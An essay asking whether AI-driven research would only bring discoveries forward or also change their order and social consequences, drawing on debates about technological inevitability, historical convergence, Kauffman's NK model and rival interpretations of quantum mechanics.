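# Would AI change the course of discovery, or only its dates?

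## What it would mean for AI to change only the dates

Technological progress comes from discoveries and inventions, most of which depend on earlier ones. Until recently, people did all the research behind them. AI systems now do some of it, and if they come to do most of it, discoveries that would have taken decades may take years. People who write about the future of technology disagree about what else would change. Some expect the same discoveries in the same order, only sooner. Others expect AI to take research in directions people would not have chosen, or think the faster pace would alter history even if every discovery stayed the same.

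The telephone illustrates the first group's view. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each filed patent papers for nearly the same device. Bell got the patent, but Kevin Kelly argues in *Progression of the Inevitable* that the world would have had telephones whichever man had won, since at least three other tinkerers had built working models years before. Without Bell, the telephone would still have arrived, perhaps a little later, and a faster inventor would have produced it a little earlier. Would AI be a faster inventor of this kind for all of research at once?

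### Idea space and the valley

Asking that about all of research requires a way to talk about discoveries nobody has made yet. Idea space is the set of all possible discoveries and inventions, in which two ideas are close together if someone who has the first can get to the second with little work.

This is mostly a metaphor, but Sarica and Luo (2024), in *The Innovation Paradox*, worked with something like an actual map of about four million technical terms from US patents granted between 1976 and 2017. A word-embedding model turns each term into a list of numbers, with similar lists for terms used in similar contexts, and the distance between two terms is how much their lists differ. Sarica and Luo measured how far each year's new terms were from older ones and found that this distance shrank over time.

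Their map differs from idea space itself. Similarity of wording is at best a proxy for how hard it is to get from one idea to another. The measure also gives the same distance in both directions, though it is harder to get from the lens to the telescope than from the telescope back to the lens. And the map can include only ideas that somebody has already had.

The dependency tree, which people often call the tech tree, puts the direction back in. It is the record of which discoveries must come before which. Nobody can build a telescope before learning to grind lenses, or light a street with electricity before learning to generate it. ("Tree" is a loose word here, since an invention can need several unrelated predecessors.)

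The dependency tree allows research to follow many different courses. Among the four discoveries above, lens grinding must come before the telescope, and electricity generation before electric light. Six different orders satisfy both rules. With ten such pairs, there are over two thousand trillion permitted orders. So anyone who thinks that AI would keep to the human order needs a reason besides the tree.

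Arguments that discovery follows a fixed course usually compare it to movement down a slope. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream that runs down into a valley by the path of least resistance. In research, height stands for something like the resources required relative to the reward, and researchers take whichever available step offers the most reward for the resources it requires.

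The picture gives a single course only if the distance between two discoveries doesn't depend on who is searching, and if every searcher agrees on which way is down. The steepest way down may differ for a person and an AI system. A calculation that takes a person a year might take an AI system an afternoon, while an experiment on slow-growing plants takes both of them the same number of seasons.

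For AI to change only the dates, the terrain must also stay fixed. Rivers cut their own beds, and research plausibly does something similar, because each success leaves behind instruments, trained people and funding that make neighbouring steps easier. Sarica and Luo's map can't be used to test this, because they computed all the distances once, from the whole run of patents, and held them fixed while adding terms year by year. There might also be more than one valley, in which case water can settle in one that is not the lowest (a local optimum). Ian James Kidd, in *Other Histories, Other Sciences*, an essay review of a book on whether science could have gone differently, suggests that someone should study how geographical metaphors affect thinking on the subject. The valley metaphor is a fair example of why, since accepting it means half accepting that research can only end up in one place.

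### An exact version

The date-shift view is the claim that AI brings forward the discoveries people would have made, in the same order, and changes nothing else. The part about discoveries can be put exactly. Let $H(t)$ be the set of discoveries that people would have made by date $t$ working alone, and let $A(t)$ be the set that the world has by date $t$ with AI at work. The view holds if there is some increasing function $f$ such that

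$$A(t) = H(f(t)) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

The function $f$ is a time change. It matches each date in the accelerated history to the date at which people alone would have reached the same state of knowledge. If $f(2035) = 2090$, then the world of 2035 with AI knows exactly what the world of 2090 would have known without it. (For AI to make things happen sooner, $f(t)$ must also be later than $t$.)

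Suppose that people alone would find discovery *a* in year 10, *b* in year 20 and *c* in year 30, and that with AI they would be found in years 1, 2 and 3. The function $f(t) = 10t$ then matches each year with AI to the corresponding year without it, so year 1 matches year 10, and so on. The speed-up needn't be steady. If AI found *a* and *b* in years 1 and 2 but *c* only in year 15, a different $f$ would fit, one that rises quickly and then slowly.

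Suppose instead that AI finds *a*, then *c*, then *b*. After its second discovery, the world has *a* and *c*. People working alone would have had nothing, then *a*, then *a* and *b*, then all three. They would never have had *a* and *c* without *b*, so no choice of $f$ gives a matching date, and the view fails.

The mismatch ends once *b* is discovered. Whether it matters before then depends on what *a*, *b* and *c* are. If *a* is cheap DNA synthesis, *b* is a method of screening orders for dangerous sequences, and *c* is a recipe for a dangerous virus, the world has the recipe for some time before it has the screening method.

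Taken literally, the test is too strict for any real history to pass, since one minor lemma out of order would be enough to fail it. Barnett and his co-authors therefore claim only that the order would be roughly the same. One way to loosen the test is to count in bigger units, so that the telephone is a single discovery and the order of its parts is ignored. This is reasonable up to a point, but if the units are big enough, the view can't fail. If "electrical technology" is one item, the order of discoveries within it no longer counts. It seems better to keep the units small and count how many pairs of discoveries have changed places. If *a*, *b*, *c* becomes *a*, *c*, *b*, one pair out of three has changed places. A thousand discoveries make 499,500 pairs, and the interesting version of the date-shift view is that AI would swap few of them, and few that matter.

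$H$ itself poses a worse difficulty. Once AI is doing research, nobody can observe what people would have done alone. Writing $H(t)$ also treats the human course as one definite sequence. If human research could easily have gone several ways, there are many possible $H$s, and an AI history might differ from one of them no more than a second run of human history would. The fair comparison is therefore between $A$ and the whole range of possible $H$s.

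This is close to how Jeroen Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, defines contingency in the history of science. He asks whether the paths history could have taken spread apart or come together again. He keeps this question separate from determinism, the belief that each state of the world permits only one later state. Even in a deterministic world, a small difference at the start can grow into a large one, so determinism alone does not support the date-shift view. Bringing AI into research is a large difference at the start, and whether the paths come together again afterward is still an open question.

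### Same discoveries, same order, same consequences

Someone who says AI will change only the dates is usually making three claims: the world will end up with the same discoveries, they will come in the same order, and they will have the same consequences for society. One of these claims can be true while another is false, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

Philosophers of science have argued mostly about the first claim. In *State of the field*, a survey of that argument, Katherina Kinzel traces its modern form to Ian Hacking, who asked, in effect, whether any successful investigation of roughly the same subject would have to contain or imply the same correct results. "Inevitabilists" answer yes and "contingentists" no. Kinzel notes that Hacking's "results" include theories and experimental facts but not technological applications or the wider social effects of science.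 An inevitabilist could therefore win the argument without having shown anything about what societies do with what they know. Answering yes also doesn't commit anyone to an order of discovery. In the case of *a*, *c*, *b*, the first claim holds and the second fails, because the final set is the same but the sequence is different.

Can the second hold while the third fails? In *Do Machines Make History?*, Robert Heilbroner (1967) argued that the technology of production follows a fixed sequence, but he was more cautious about whether technology then settles how people live and work together. One of his examples is Hero of Alexandria, who made a steam engine in antiquity, long before anyone built a steam-mill. This isn't a clean case, because the age of the steam-mill also had iron-casting and machine tools that Hero lacked, so the two societies had different sets of discoveries. The Soviet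 Union, which he also mentions, is a better example because its technical base resembled that of old-fashioned capitalism but its political order did not. Heilbroner expected the computer to bring technicians and bureaucrats, but declined to predict whether capitalists or commissars would be in charge of them.

Speed is a second reason the third claim could fail. For the consequences to stay the same, the function $f$ that shifts the discoveries in time must also apply to everything else, including laws, habits, and the time a government takes to notice a problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, grant that if every historical process accelerated uniformly, the same events would simply happen faster. They don't expect this, because people would still think and learn at their old pace. When they imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten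 years, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The physics happens in the same order, but people have a tenth of the time to decide what to do about it.

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord represents the condition of humanity at any moment as a point in a space with dimensions such as technological capacity, coordination and wisdom. History is then a path through that space. Ord notes in a footnote that anyone who uses this representation must choose whether to count trajectories as different if they follow the same path at different speeds, or linger at different points on it.

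The date-shift view, in its full form, is that AI leaves humanity on the same path and changes only the speed. Speed seems to matter, both to a person who dies of a disease five years before the cure and to anyone who thinks the world is safer lingering at some points than at others. If we treated trajectories that differ only in speed as the same, AI would by definition have changed nothing. Ord works with two simple kinds of time change. An advancement moves the whole future earlier by a fixed amount ($f(t) = t + \delta$), and a speed-up compresses it by a constant factor ($f(t) = \gamma t$, as with the factor of ten above).

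Suppose we keep only two of the dimensions, technology and wisdom, and that people alone would have passed through (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). If AI speeds up technology but leaves wisdom at 1, the world arrives at (3, 1), which is not on the human path. This is the same failure as having *a* and *c* without *b*, and it can happen even when the technologies themselves arrive in the right order.

### The same end by another route

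Much of the appeal of the date-shift view comes from a weaker idea, that all successful research eventually reaches the same results. The physicist Steven Weinberg, whom Kinzel identifies as Hacking's model inevitabilist, believed that physics will eventually reach a final theory whatever culture it starts from. If he is right, human physics and AI physics will agree in the end, but they could still take different routes there. Kidd makes the general point that one can think the end results of science are inevitable and the particular paths to them highly contingent.

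How comforting eventual agreement is depends on how long it takes. According to Kinzel, the philosopher Léna Soler holds that the dispute between inevitabilists and contingentists must at some point depend on whether different courses of science converge in the long run, and on how long that would take. A wait of a thousand years might not matter for Weinberg's purposes, but it could be most of what matters to the people who have to live through it. By then, a world that took a different route may also have done things that no later agreement in physics can undo.

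Barnett and his co-authors think that physical constraints and economic incentives set technology on essentially one course, which people can hasten or delay but not redirect. The physicist Michael Nielsen, interviewed on the Dwarkesh Podcast, thinks the tech tree is so large that nobody will ever explore most of it, which makes the choice of direction matter more the further we advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse think history could change even if every discovery stayed the same, because AI would speed up some kinds of research more than others and would barely speed up human judgement and institutions.

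## The case that technology follows one course

The October 2025 essay by Barnett and colleagues starts from a practical question: should companies build AI tools that assist workers, or AI agents that replace them? The three answer that nobody really has this choice. Agents will be so much more useful than tools that somebody will build them. They rest this on a general theory of technology, which comes to four premises:

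1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, and this limits what people can invent and when.
2. People usually invent a technology soon after its prerequisites are in place.
3. Societies with no contact arrive at the same basic technologies when they face similar problems.
4. When a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, whoever does without it falls behind, so efforts to prevent it fail.

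On this view, humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever anyone chooses now. Obstacles can delay a technology but can't prevent it, so humanity has less control over its course than people like to think.

The three also have a commercial stake in what they call inevitable. They founded Mechanize, a company that works toward automating the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Luke Drago, who answers them point by point in *Technocalvinism*, has a stake too. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which is building AI meant to keep individual people economically useful. Each company can recruit more easily if people agree with its founders about whether the future is settled.

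### How soon inventions follow

The dependency tree permits far too many orders to fix the course alone. The claim that inventions come soon after they become possible is what narrows it down. Let $t_i$ be the date of invention $i$, and let $\ell_i$ be the lag between the arrival of its last prerequisite and the invention itself. Then

$$t_i = \max_{j} t_j + \ell_i,$$

where $j$ runs over the prerequisites of $i$. If a machine needs an alloy that arrives in year 50 and an engine that arrives in year 80, and the lag is two years, the machine arrives in year 82.

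If inventions are made within a year or two of becoming possible, two of them can change places only if they become possible at nearly the same time, though small delays can still add up along a long chain of inventions. When the lag is centuries, people's interests and habits can greatly affect which invention comes first.

Barnett and colleagues argue that the lag between an invention becoming possible and being made is short. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain ran their first jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. If strangers keep inventing the same thing at the same time, the date can't depend much on who they are. The most recent example is GPT-4, a language model OpenAI trained in 2022. Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that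 the computing power for a model of that level first became available around 2020, which makes the lag about two years.

Computing power was only one of the prerequisites, though. Drago points out that Google published the transformer, the network design behind models like GPT-4, when secrecy would probably have been more profitable, and that OpenAI began with money from donors who expected no return. If Google had kept the design secret, such models might have come later, even with the chips available. The chips also depended on human choices, since Nvidia's revenue reflects what people decided to buy. And any list of inventions and their lags is biased toward short lags, because it leaves out things that became possible but that nobody invented.

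In 1967 Heilbroner argued that technology has "one and only one grand avenue of advance", partly because it does not leap ahead. Nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to get power from the atom in 1700. The absence of leaps is good evidence that prerequisites matter but weaker evidence for a single avenue, because progress would look just as gradual along any of many possible avenues if each step depended on the one before.

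### Societies that developed apart

When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their civilization had developed separately from his for over 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues note that both civilizations still had irrigated and terraced farming, cities on rectangular grids, the concept of zero, currency, monumental stone buildings, and a monarch with a hereditary nobility, tax officials and a standing army. They infer that a problem societies face often has only one efficient solution.

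Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, makes the best attempt to test whether inventions arise in the same order in different regions, which the similarities in 1519 cannot show. He used the archaeologist John Troeng's catalogue of 53 prehistoric inventions that arose separately in three regions: Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia together with Australia. Twenty-two of them also arose in the Americas. With a statistician's help, Kelly compared the sequences and got a coefficient of 0.93 for the three regions and 0.85 for all four, where 1.00 would be a perfect match. Part of the match is trivial, since people need blades before they can make axes. But Kelly also finds that rock art always comes before sewing, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

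The figure of 0.93 leaves room for some reordering, and how much depends on what it measures. Kelly says that anything above 0.50 is better than random. That would fit the share of pairs of inventions that come in the same order, since guessing gets half of them right. On that reading, 7 per cent of pairs are out of order, or nearly a hundred of the 1,378 pairs that 53 inventions make. If the figure is an ordinary rank correlation, the share out of order is probably nearer 11 per cent. Either result supports the idea of a single rough order.

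The comparison has some weaknesses. The catalogue contains only inventions that at least three regions made, so an invention that one of them missed can't lower the score. The list also starts in the early Stone Age, and it is easier to match the order of inventions tens of thousands of years apart than of those close together in time. The match is also worse when the comparison includes the Americas, which were the most isolated of the four regions. Even there, the first settlers came from Asia over a land bridge and presumably brought some of the older inventions with them.

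There are clear failures to converge outside the catalogue. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Advances in archaeology allow us to understand political evolution and social change* mentions two that contradicted older theories of uniform growth: metal came late to Mesoamerica, and the Andes had no text-based writing before the Spanish conquest. Barnett and his co-authors count writing among the inventions that separate civilizations each made, yet the Incas ran an empire without it, keeping records on knotted cords. Whether the Incas converged with everyone else therefore depends on whether the invention is described as "writing" or "a way to keep records". The theory needs a rule for choosing between those descriptions that doesn't depend on which one shows convergence.

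Kelly accepts that whether discoveries converge depends on how they are described. He thinks general ideas are inevitable but their particular forms are not. During the Second World War, for example, six teams in four countries separately worked out the same formula for the critical mass that a nuclear chain reaction needs. Their versions differed in notation, emphasis and assumptions. Four teams treated the formula as only theory, while two used it in their experiments, and one of those two built the bomb.

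Electric power is a similar case on a larger scale. *Technological inevitability* (2008) describes the historian Thomas Hughes's finding that the same basic science could be turned into machines in many ways, and that different countries developed substantially different power systems from it. Barnett and his co-authors expect the technologies, their order, and the way people develop them to be roughly the same, but the last of these has the least support.

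### The wheel in Mexico

The Aztecs knew about the wheel, and toys in Mesoamerica had wheels, but nobody there built a cart. Drago takes this to mean that either civilizations can choose which technologies to pursue or the best technology for a problem doesn't always appear.

Some historians say the carts were missing because there were no suitable animals to pull them. Drago answers that people can push carts and wheelbarrows, and that the Maya had built raised limestone roads, one of them over sixty miles long. He adds that the Incas had llamas, which can pull carts, but used them only as pack animals. The llama example adds little to his argument, because llamas lived in the Andes, thousands of kilometres from the wheeled toys, and nobody in his example had both the animal and the wheel.

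A defender of the single course can also reply that a wheeled toy isn't a transport technology. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, argues similarly that a device too weak, expensive or unreliable for real use might as well not exist. Its example is Hero's steam engine, which fitted on a table, whereas Thomas Newcomen's working engine of the eighteenth century needed its own shed. Heilbroner thinks that useful steam power needed enough accumulated capital to support the industries behind it, as well as the iron-casting that Hero lacked.

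The claim that inventions soon follow their prerequisites fits steam engines well, but handcarts less well. A handcart needs two wheels, an axle and a flat road. The Maya had flat roads but no handcarts, perhaps because wheels that could bear a load were too hard to make with stone tools. If such wheels weren't too hard to make, a useful invention was within reach for centuries and nobody made it, which contradicts the claim.

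The defender can then reply that wheeled transport was only delayed, since Mexico City is full of cars today. Drago expects this reply and calls it unfalsifiable, because if any delay is acceptable, no missing invention can count against the theory. Also, Europeans brought wheeled vehicles to Mexico, so the cars there today are no evidence that Mesoamericans would have developed wheeled transport on their own.

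### Which technologies can people refuse?

People have rejected some technologies. The United States nearly ended its nuclear power industry, and no country has developed human cloning. Barnett and colleagues expect efforts to prevent a technology to fail only where its advantage is quick and overwhelming. They argue that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal, oil, gas and dams also produce energy. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. Barnett and colleagues think cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country any real competitive advantage, and only about one generation has passed since it became feasible.

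Drago objects that the theory has narrowed. It began as a claim that technologies in general appear almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, but ended up covering only those that offer a decisive advantage. He also suspects that the theory is circular, because the only test of whether an advantage is decisive is whether the technology arrives.

The objection about shrinking is a little unfair, because the two claims answer different questions. One is about when inventions appear if nobody interferes, and the other is about when interference works. The problem of meaning is more serious, but it can be solved. Barnett and his co-authors could decide beforehand which technologies count as decisive, using the three marks they already mention: no good substitute, a large advantage, and a quick one. If the major powers still went without such a technology for fifty years, their claim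 would be false. The claim would then be testable, but it would cover only a small number of technologies. People might still decide which of the rest come first.

Their historical examples are also limited because they all concern attempts to stop existing technology from spreading. Catholic monarchies tried to censor the printing press, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and the United States restricted strong encryption in the 1990s. All three efforts failed. These failures show that it is hard to hold back something others can copy, but they are weak evidence about which of several uninvented things people will invent next. Even the record on spread is mixed. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, but several others that could build them, such as Japan and Germany, have not (though both live under American protection).

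One argument holds that competition makes AI inevitable. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace it to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that people had so much to gain from superintelligent machines that they would stop at nothing to build them first. Fisher and Severini observe that this belief itself adds to the competitive pressure. A government that expects its rivals to build the technology regardless has a reason to hurry, and by hurrying it confirms what its rivals expected. If the race comes about this way, physics and economics make the outcome inevitable only if enough people believe that it is.

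### What will exist in the end

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, makes a more cautious claim that doesn't specify the order of discoveries. His technological completion conjecture is that as long as scientific and technological effort doesn't effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He argues that if funders neglect a capability, researchers may still reach it by an indirect route, or general progress may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

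The conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to develop with any amount of effort, or people might never develop something that they could have. But the wheel and the Incas' lack of an alphabet aren't evidence against the conjecture, because it sets no deadline. It is also about capabilities rather than specific inventions, so a society that can keep records satisfies it with or without an alphabet.

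It is much weaker than the date-shift view in what it says about the route. If people would obtain three capabilities in one order and AI obtains them in the reverse order, the date-shift view fails, but both histories satisfy the conjecture. (About the destination, the conjecture is the bolder of the two. The date-shift view doesn't imply that people would ever obtain everything.)

Bostrom allows that the Industrial Revolution might have come at another time or not at all, and that technological development may have forks where either path is open. He adds that the outcome of having all these capabilities may depend on the order in which they arrive. So one can consistently accept the conjecture and still want protective technologies to come before dangerous ones.

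*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to the Mechanize essay by a self-described technodeterminist, makes the same point about politics. It argues that Britain was always going to lose its empire because it was too small to keep one, but that its colonies left in different ways. The United States left quickly, Canada and Australia left slowly and calmly, and India's independence came with hundreds of thousands of deaths and left the country in border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours. The essay also corrects the picture of the valley. Water runs downhill, but much of it sits in lakes and glaciers, and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years.

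Another objection is that a few people and events have far larger effects than the rest. On 26 September 1983, Soviet warning systems reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and did not report an attack. He was right, and if he had followed protocol there might have been a nuclear war. This is strong evidence that individuals can matter to history, but it counts less clearly against a fixed order of invention, since Petrov's decision didn't move any discovery ahead of another. It affected whether research would continue at all, and Bostrom's conjecture applies only if research continues.

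Exceptional researchers are the better test of whether the order of discovery is fixed. Kelly concludes that even Albert Einstein was ahead of the inevitable by "maybe 10 years". He bases this estimate on Einstein's biographer Walter Isaacson, who wrote that somebody else would have found relativity but gave ten years as the minimum time it would have taken.

The formula for $t_i$ partly answers whether a delay of ten years or more would spread to everything that came after. A late invention delays a later one only if it is the last prerequisite to arrive. In the example of the machine, the alloy arrives in year 50 and the engine in year 80. If the alloy is twenty years late, the machine still arrives in year 82, because the alloy still arrives before the engine. If the engine is twenty years late, the machine is also twenty years late.

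### From people to AI researchers

Barnett and colleagues compare technology to evolution. Vertebrates and cephalopods (the group that includes squid and octopuses) evolved eyes separately, and both ended up with a cornea, a lens, an iris, a retina, muscles to move the eye and an optic nerve. Drago answers that there are a great many ways to survive and that species often don't converge on the same one. People have two eyes, for example, and spiders have eight.

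The eyes support both sides. In vertebrates the nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole in it, which gives us a blind spot. In cephalopods the fibres leave from behind, so there is no blind spot. Insects have compound eyes, which don't form an image with a single lens. So the camera eye evolved more than once, with different wiring, and another kind of eye evolved too. We also can't tell from two finished eyes whether their parts appeared in the same order.

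The two camera eyes are alike because both had to form images from light under the same optics, and both developed from living tissue by small inherited changes. We should expect similar results when the problem, the physics and the means of search are all similar.

The evidence from human history has the same limitation. The Aztecs and the Spaniards differed in language, religion and politics, but they had the same hands, needed the same food and thought at the same speed. If they converged, that suggests differences *among people* don't much alter the course of technology. The date-shift view is the stronger claim that the course would stay the same even if the researchers were no longer people.

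Barnett and his co-authors mainly discuss whether people can avoid building AI that replaces workers. About research after that, they say only that full automation would bring an age of unprecedented invention. They claim that people's choices do not alter the course of technology, but they don't argue that AI researchers would follow the same course. That would also require whatever keeps people on the course to keep AI systems on it. On their theory, that is physical constraints and economic incentives. The physics will be the same. The incentives may be fairly similar, at least while AI systems work for companies and governments that want what they wanted before. But the path of least resistance also depends on what each piece of research costs, and AI changes those costs.

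Suppose that two inventions become possible in year 0. One is a new catalyst, which takes people nine years of calculation and one year in the laboratory. The other is a new crop, which takes one year of planning and seven years of growing plants. Without AI, people get the crop in year 8 and the catalyst in year 10. If AI made every kind of work ten times faster, the crop would still come first and only the dates would change. If AI instead made the thinking almost instant but didn't speed up the work in the laboratory and the fields, the catalyst would arrive in year 1 and the crop in year 7. The order would reverse without anyone choosing a new direction. Technology would still follow the path of least resistance, as Barnett and his co-authors say it must, but AI would have changed which path that was.

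Their argument therefore applies to AI researchers only if AI speeds up different kinds of research by about the same factor, or if the differences are too small to change the order of many important discoveries. The speedups might be similar if slow experiments and construction took up a similar share of the work in every field, but that seems unlikely for fields as different as mathematics and plant breeding.

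## The case that there are many courses

Different starting points lead to the same outcome only if there is just one outcome to reach. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould believed that the history of life could have had a great many outcomes. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he imagined rewinding the tape of life to some early moment and letting it run again. He expected every replay to turn out radically different, because even a slight, seemingly trivial early change would send evolution another way.

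The same might be true of technology, but it doesn't follow from Gould's view of life and needs its own argument. Mutations occur regardless of whether they help, while inventors can compare designs before building any of them, copy each other, and start over when a design goes wrong, so they might find the same good designs from many starting points even if evolution would not.

### A tree too large to explore

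Michael Nielsen, one of the pioneers of quantum computing, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2026 that an alien civilisation would probably have very different science and technology from ours. He thinks that knowing the basic rules of the universe is only the start, because most of what is worth knowing lies in their consequences. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, had assumed that a civilisation spends a couple of hundred years working out how the universe works, and then has the same science as everyone else.

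Nielsen's main example is computer science. In the 1930s Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and others worked out what computation is, which gave the field its theory of everything at the outset. People have spent the ninety years since finding out what the theory allows. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without agreeing on a secret key beforehand, was implicit in the ideas of the 1930s, but nobody found it for decades. Physics may be similar. Schoolchildren learn that matter has three phases, but physicists have added superconductors, superfluids, Bose-Einstein condensates and more, and Nielsen expects them to start designing new ones.

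If a few rules have that many consequences, different civilisations may explore different parts of them. People depend heavily on sight, while some other animals depend more on hearing, and this might affect which kinds of ideas come easily. Nielsen says all this is speculation.

Patel objected that some discoveries, such as general relativity, are so fundamental that every civilisation would make them. Nielsen suggested that counting might be another, but he doubted that everyone who counts would arrive at our decimal notation, and wondered whether we have missed a better one. Patel also suspected that fields run out of good ideas. By his account, the density of transistors on a chip has risen about 40 per cent a year, but only because the number of researchers working on it has grown by about 9 per cent a year. If he is right, there may be fewer discoveries left to choose from than Nielsen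 thinks.

Nielsen answered by comparing discovery to the dessert table at a wedding. Guests take the best desserts first, so the choice gets worse unless somebody keeps restocking the table, as new fields do for discovery. Computer science, for example, grew out of obscure questions in logic and suddenly gave young people major discoveries to make. He granted that returns often diminish within a field.

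Nielsen says the best desserts on the table go first because the guests have similar tastes. Such guests would empty the table in a similar order however large it was and however often somebody restocked it. The size of the tree makes different courses possible, but searchers will take them only if they also disagree about which step is best, and his argument includes no reason to think they do.

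Some of the best evidence that searchers can differ this much comes from biology. Nielsen compares proteins to a library of machines from an alien civilisation. Biologists know of hundreds of millions of proteins and understand very few. The ribosome, a machine in our cells, builds proteins to order, while 3D printers still don't work very well after twenty years of high expectations. Beyond the analogy, proteins are part of a real case of two searchers facing the same physics. Natural selection and human engineers have mostly produced very different things, though both have produced a lens that focuses an image. An AI system that learned from human writing would presumably differ less from human searchers than natural selection does.

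Quantum computing is an example from human history. Nielsen thinks that John von Neumann, who did pioneering work on computers and wrote an important book on quantum mechanics, could have invented it in the 1950s. The founding papers, by Richard Feynman and David Deutsch, came only in the 1980s, after personal computers had made more people curious about computation and physicists had learned to trap single ions. The idea seems to have been available for about thirty years before anyone took it seriously, because the papers were theoretical and combined theories that had existed for decades. If trapped ions and personal computers were prerequisites, though, the idea came soon after it became possible, as Barnett and his co-authors would expect.

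Nielsen would accept technological determinism low in the tree, where progress is relatively simple. This fits Kelly's finding that separate regions made their prehistoric inventions in much the same order. On this view, Kelly's list of early inventions is little evidence about the higher branches. Nielsen's evidence that people already choose among those branches is weak, though. He mentions the restrictions on DDT, chlorofluorocarbons and nuclear weapons, but he admits that governments acted in each case after the invention existed.

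### When every search ends in the same place

The biologist Stuart Kauffman's NK model makes it possible to say exactly when going downhill leads everyone to the same valley. A design has $N$ components, each with two possible settings, so ten components allow $2^{10} = 1024$ designs. Each component contributes something to the quality of the design. How much it contributes depends on its own setting and on the settings of $K$ other components, and the modeller draws the contributions at random. A searcher changes one component at a time and keeps the change only if the design improves. (Kauffman treats better designs as higher, so his searchers climb peaks. The valley picture is the same thing upside down.)

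With $K = 0$, no component affects any other. Each has a setting that is better regardless of the others, so any design except the best one can be improved by changing one component. Every search therefore ends at the single optimum.

Even when there is only one valley, so that all searchers end up in the same place, they can take different routes there. Someone who starts with all ten components in the wrong setting can correct them in any of 3,628,800 orders.

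Interactions between components can create more valleys. A metric bolt works with a metric nut, and an imperial bolt works with an imperial nut, but a mixed pair doesn't work. Even if metric were slightly better, someone with an imperial pair couldn't switch to it one part at a time.

With $K = N - 1$, every component affects every other, and changing one of them changes all the contributions. The quality of a design then gives no information about the quality of its neighbours. A design is a local optimum if it beats the $N$ designs that differ from it in one component. Each of these $N + 1$ designs is equally likely to be the best of the group, so the chance is $1/(N+1)$, and the expected number of local optima is

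$$\frac{2^N}{N+1}.$$

For $N = 10$ this is 1024/11, or about 93. Where a search ends now depends on where it started and which improvements it happened to try first.

Researchers followed the path of least resistance in both versions of the model, but in one of them they could get stuck in any of about 93 places. Convergence therefore also requires that the value of one discovery or method not depend too much on which others people have adopted. Nobody has measured $K$ for science as a whole, and it probably varies between fields.

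The model also leaves out large jumps, among other features of research. If a searcher can change up to two components at once, a design must be better than 55 others, instead of 10, to be a local optimum, and the expected number of local optima falls from 93 to about 18. With up to three changes at once, it falls to about 6. A searcher that could compare all 1,024 designs would find the best one from any start. An AI system that can test more combinations than people can will therefore get stuck at fewer designs. Two such systems would be more likely to end at the same design, but they would also move on from designs where people would have stopped.

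Kauffman's terrain is also fixed, whereas in research a new field can restock Nielsen's table. Kauffman's searcher must give up one design to try another, but scientists can keep both. An engineer can use Newton's mechanics for a bridge and Einstein's for a navigation satellite, and different laboratories can work on rival ideas at the same time. A scientific community should therefore get stuck less easily than the model's single searcher.

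### Could another physics have worked as well?

Inevitabilists and contingentists disagree about whether another successful science would have to reach our results. Hacking (2000), in *How Inevitable Are the Results of Successful Science?*, sets aside the banal point that we could have failed to be successful scientists at all. His main example of a contingentist is Andrew Pickering. According to Kinzel, Hacking takes Pickering to mean that high-energy physics after the Second World War could have been just as successful without anything like quarks. Hacking rated himself a 2 on a scale from 1 (strong inevitabilist) to 5 (strong contingentist).

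Quantum mechanics provides a more developed alternative. On the standard account, which Niels Bohr and others worked out in Copenhagen, an electron generally has no definite position until someone measures it, and the result is a matter of chance. In 1952 David Bohm published a version in which every particle always has a definite position and a wave guides its motion. Nothing in this version happens by chance, and the probabilities reflect only our ignorance of where the particles are. Louis de Broglie had proposed the central idea in 1927 but gave it up when he couldn't answer Wolfgang Pauli's objections.

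In *Quantum Mechanics* (1994), James Cushing argues that historical accident helped to decide between the Copenhagen interpretation and the guiding-wave theory of de Broglie and Bohm. *QM doesn't rule OK*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education, compares this to technology, where the winner among rivals owes much to accident and need not be the best. Cushing also imagines a history in which the guiding wave won. As *Copenhagen versus Bohmian Interpretations of Quantum Theory* (Loewer 1998) summarises it, if de Broglie had been able to answer Pauli's objections, and if someone had discovered Bell's theorem in the 1920s, physicists might have adopted the guiding wave and would then have had little reason to switch to Copenhagen. A common complaint against Bohm's version is that it requires some influence between distant events, but Bell's theorem shows that any theory that reproduces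 the quantum statistics must do so.

Physicists who began with Bohm's version might not have stayed with it. In *Whatever happened to Bohm?*, Euan Squires asks how long they would have taken to notice that they could predict an experiment without calculating the particles' paths. If they had then dropped the paths, they might have ended up with something close to the standard theory.

Cushing's example also depends on the two versions being equally successful. Loewer thinks they are, for all practical purposes, as long as we ignore relativity. They differ in principle, because measurement changes the wave abruptly only in the Copenhagen version, but nobody can in practice make the measurements that would reveal this. Wallace argues in *The sky is blue, and other reasons quantum mechanics is not underdetermined* (2022) that ignoring relativity concedes far too much. Bohm's version works for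 a fixed number of slow particles, and attempts to extend it have made very little progress. Most of the evidence for quantum mechanics needs quantum field theory somewhere in the calculation, including the quantitative account of how air scatters sunlight and makes the sky blue. If Wallace is right, Bohm's version isn't an equally successful alternative to the physics we have.

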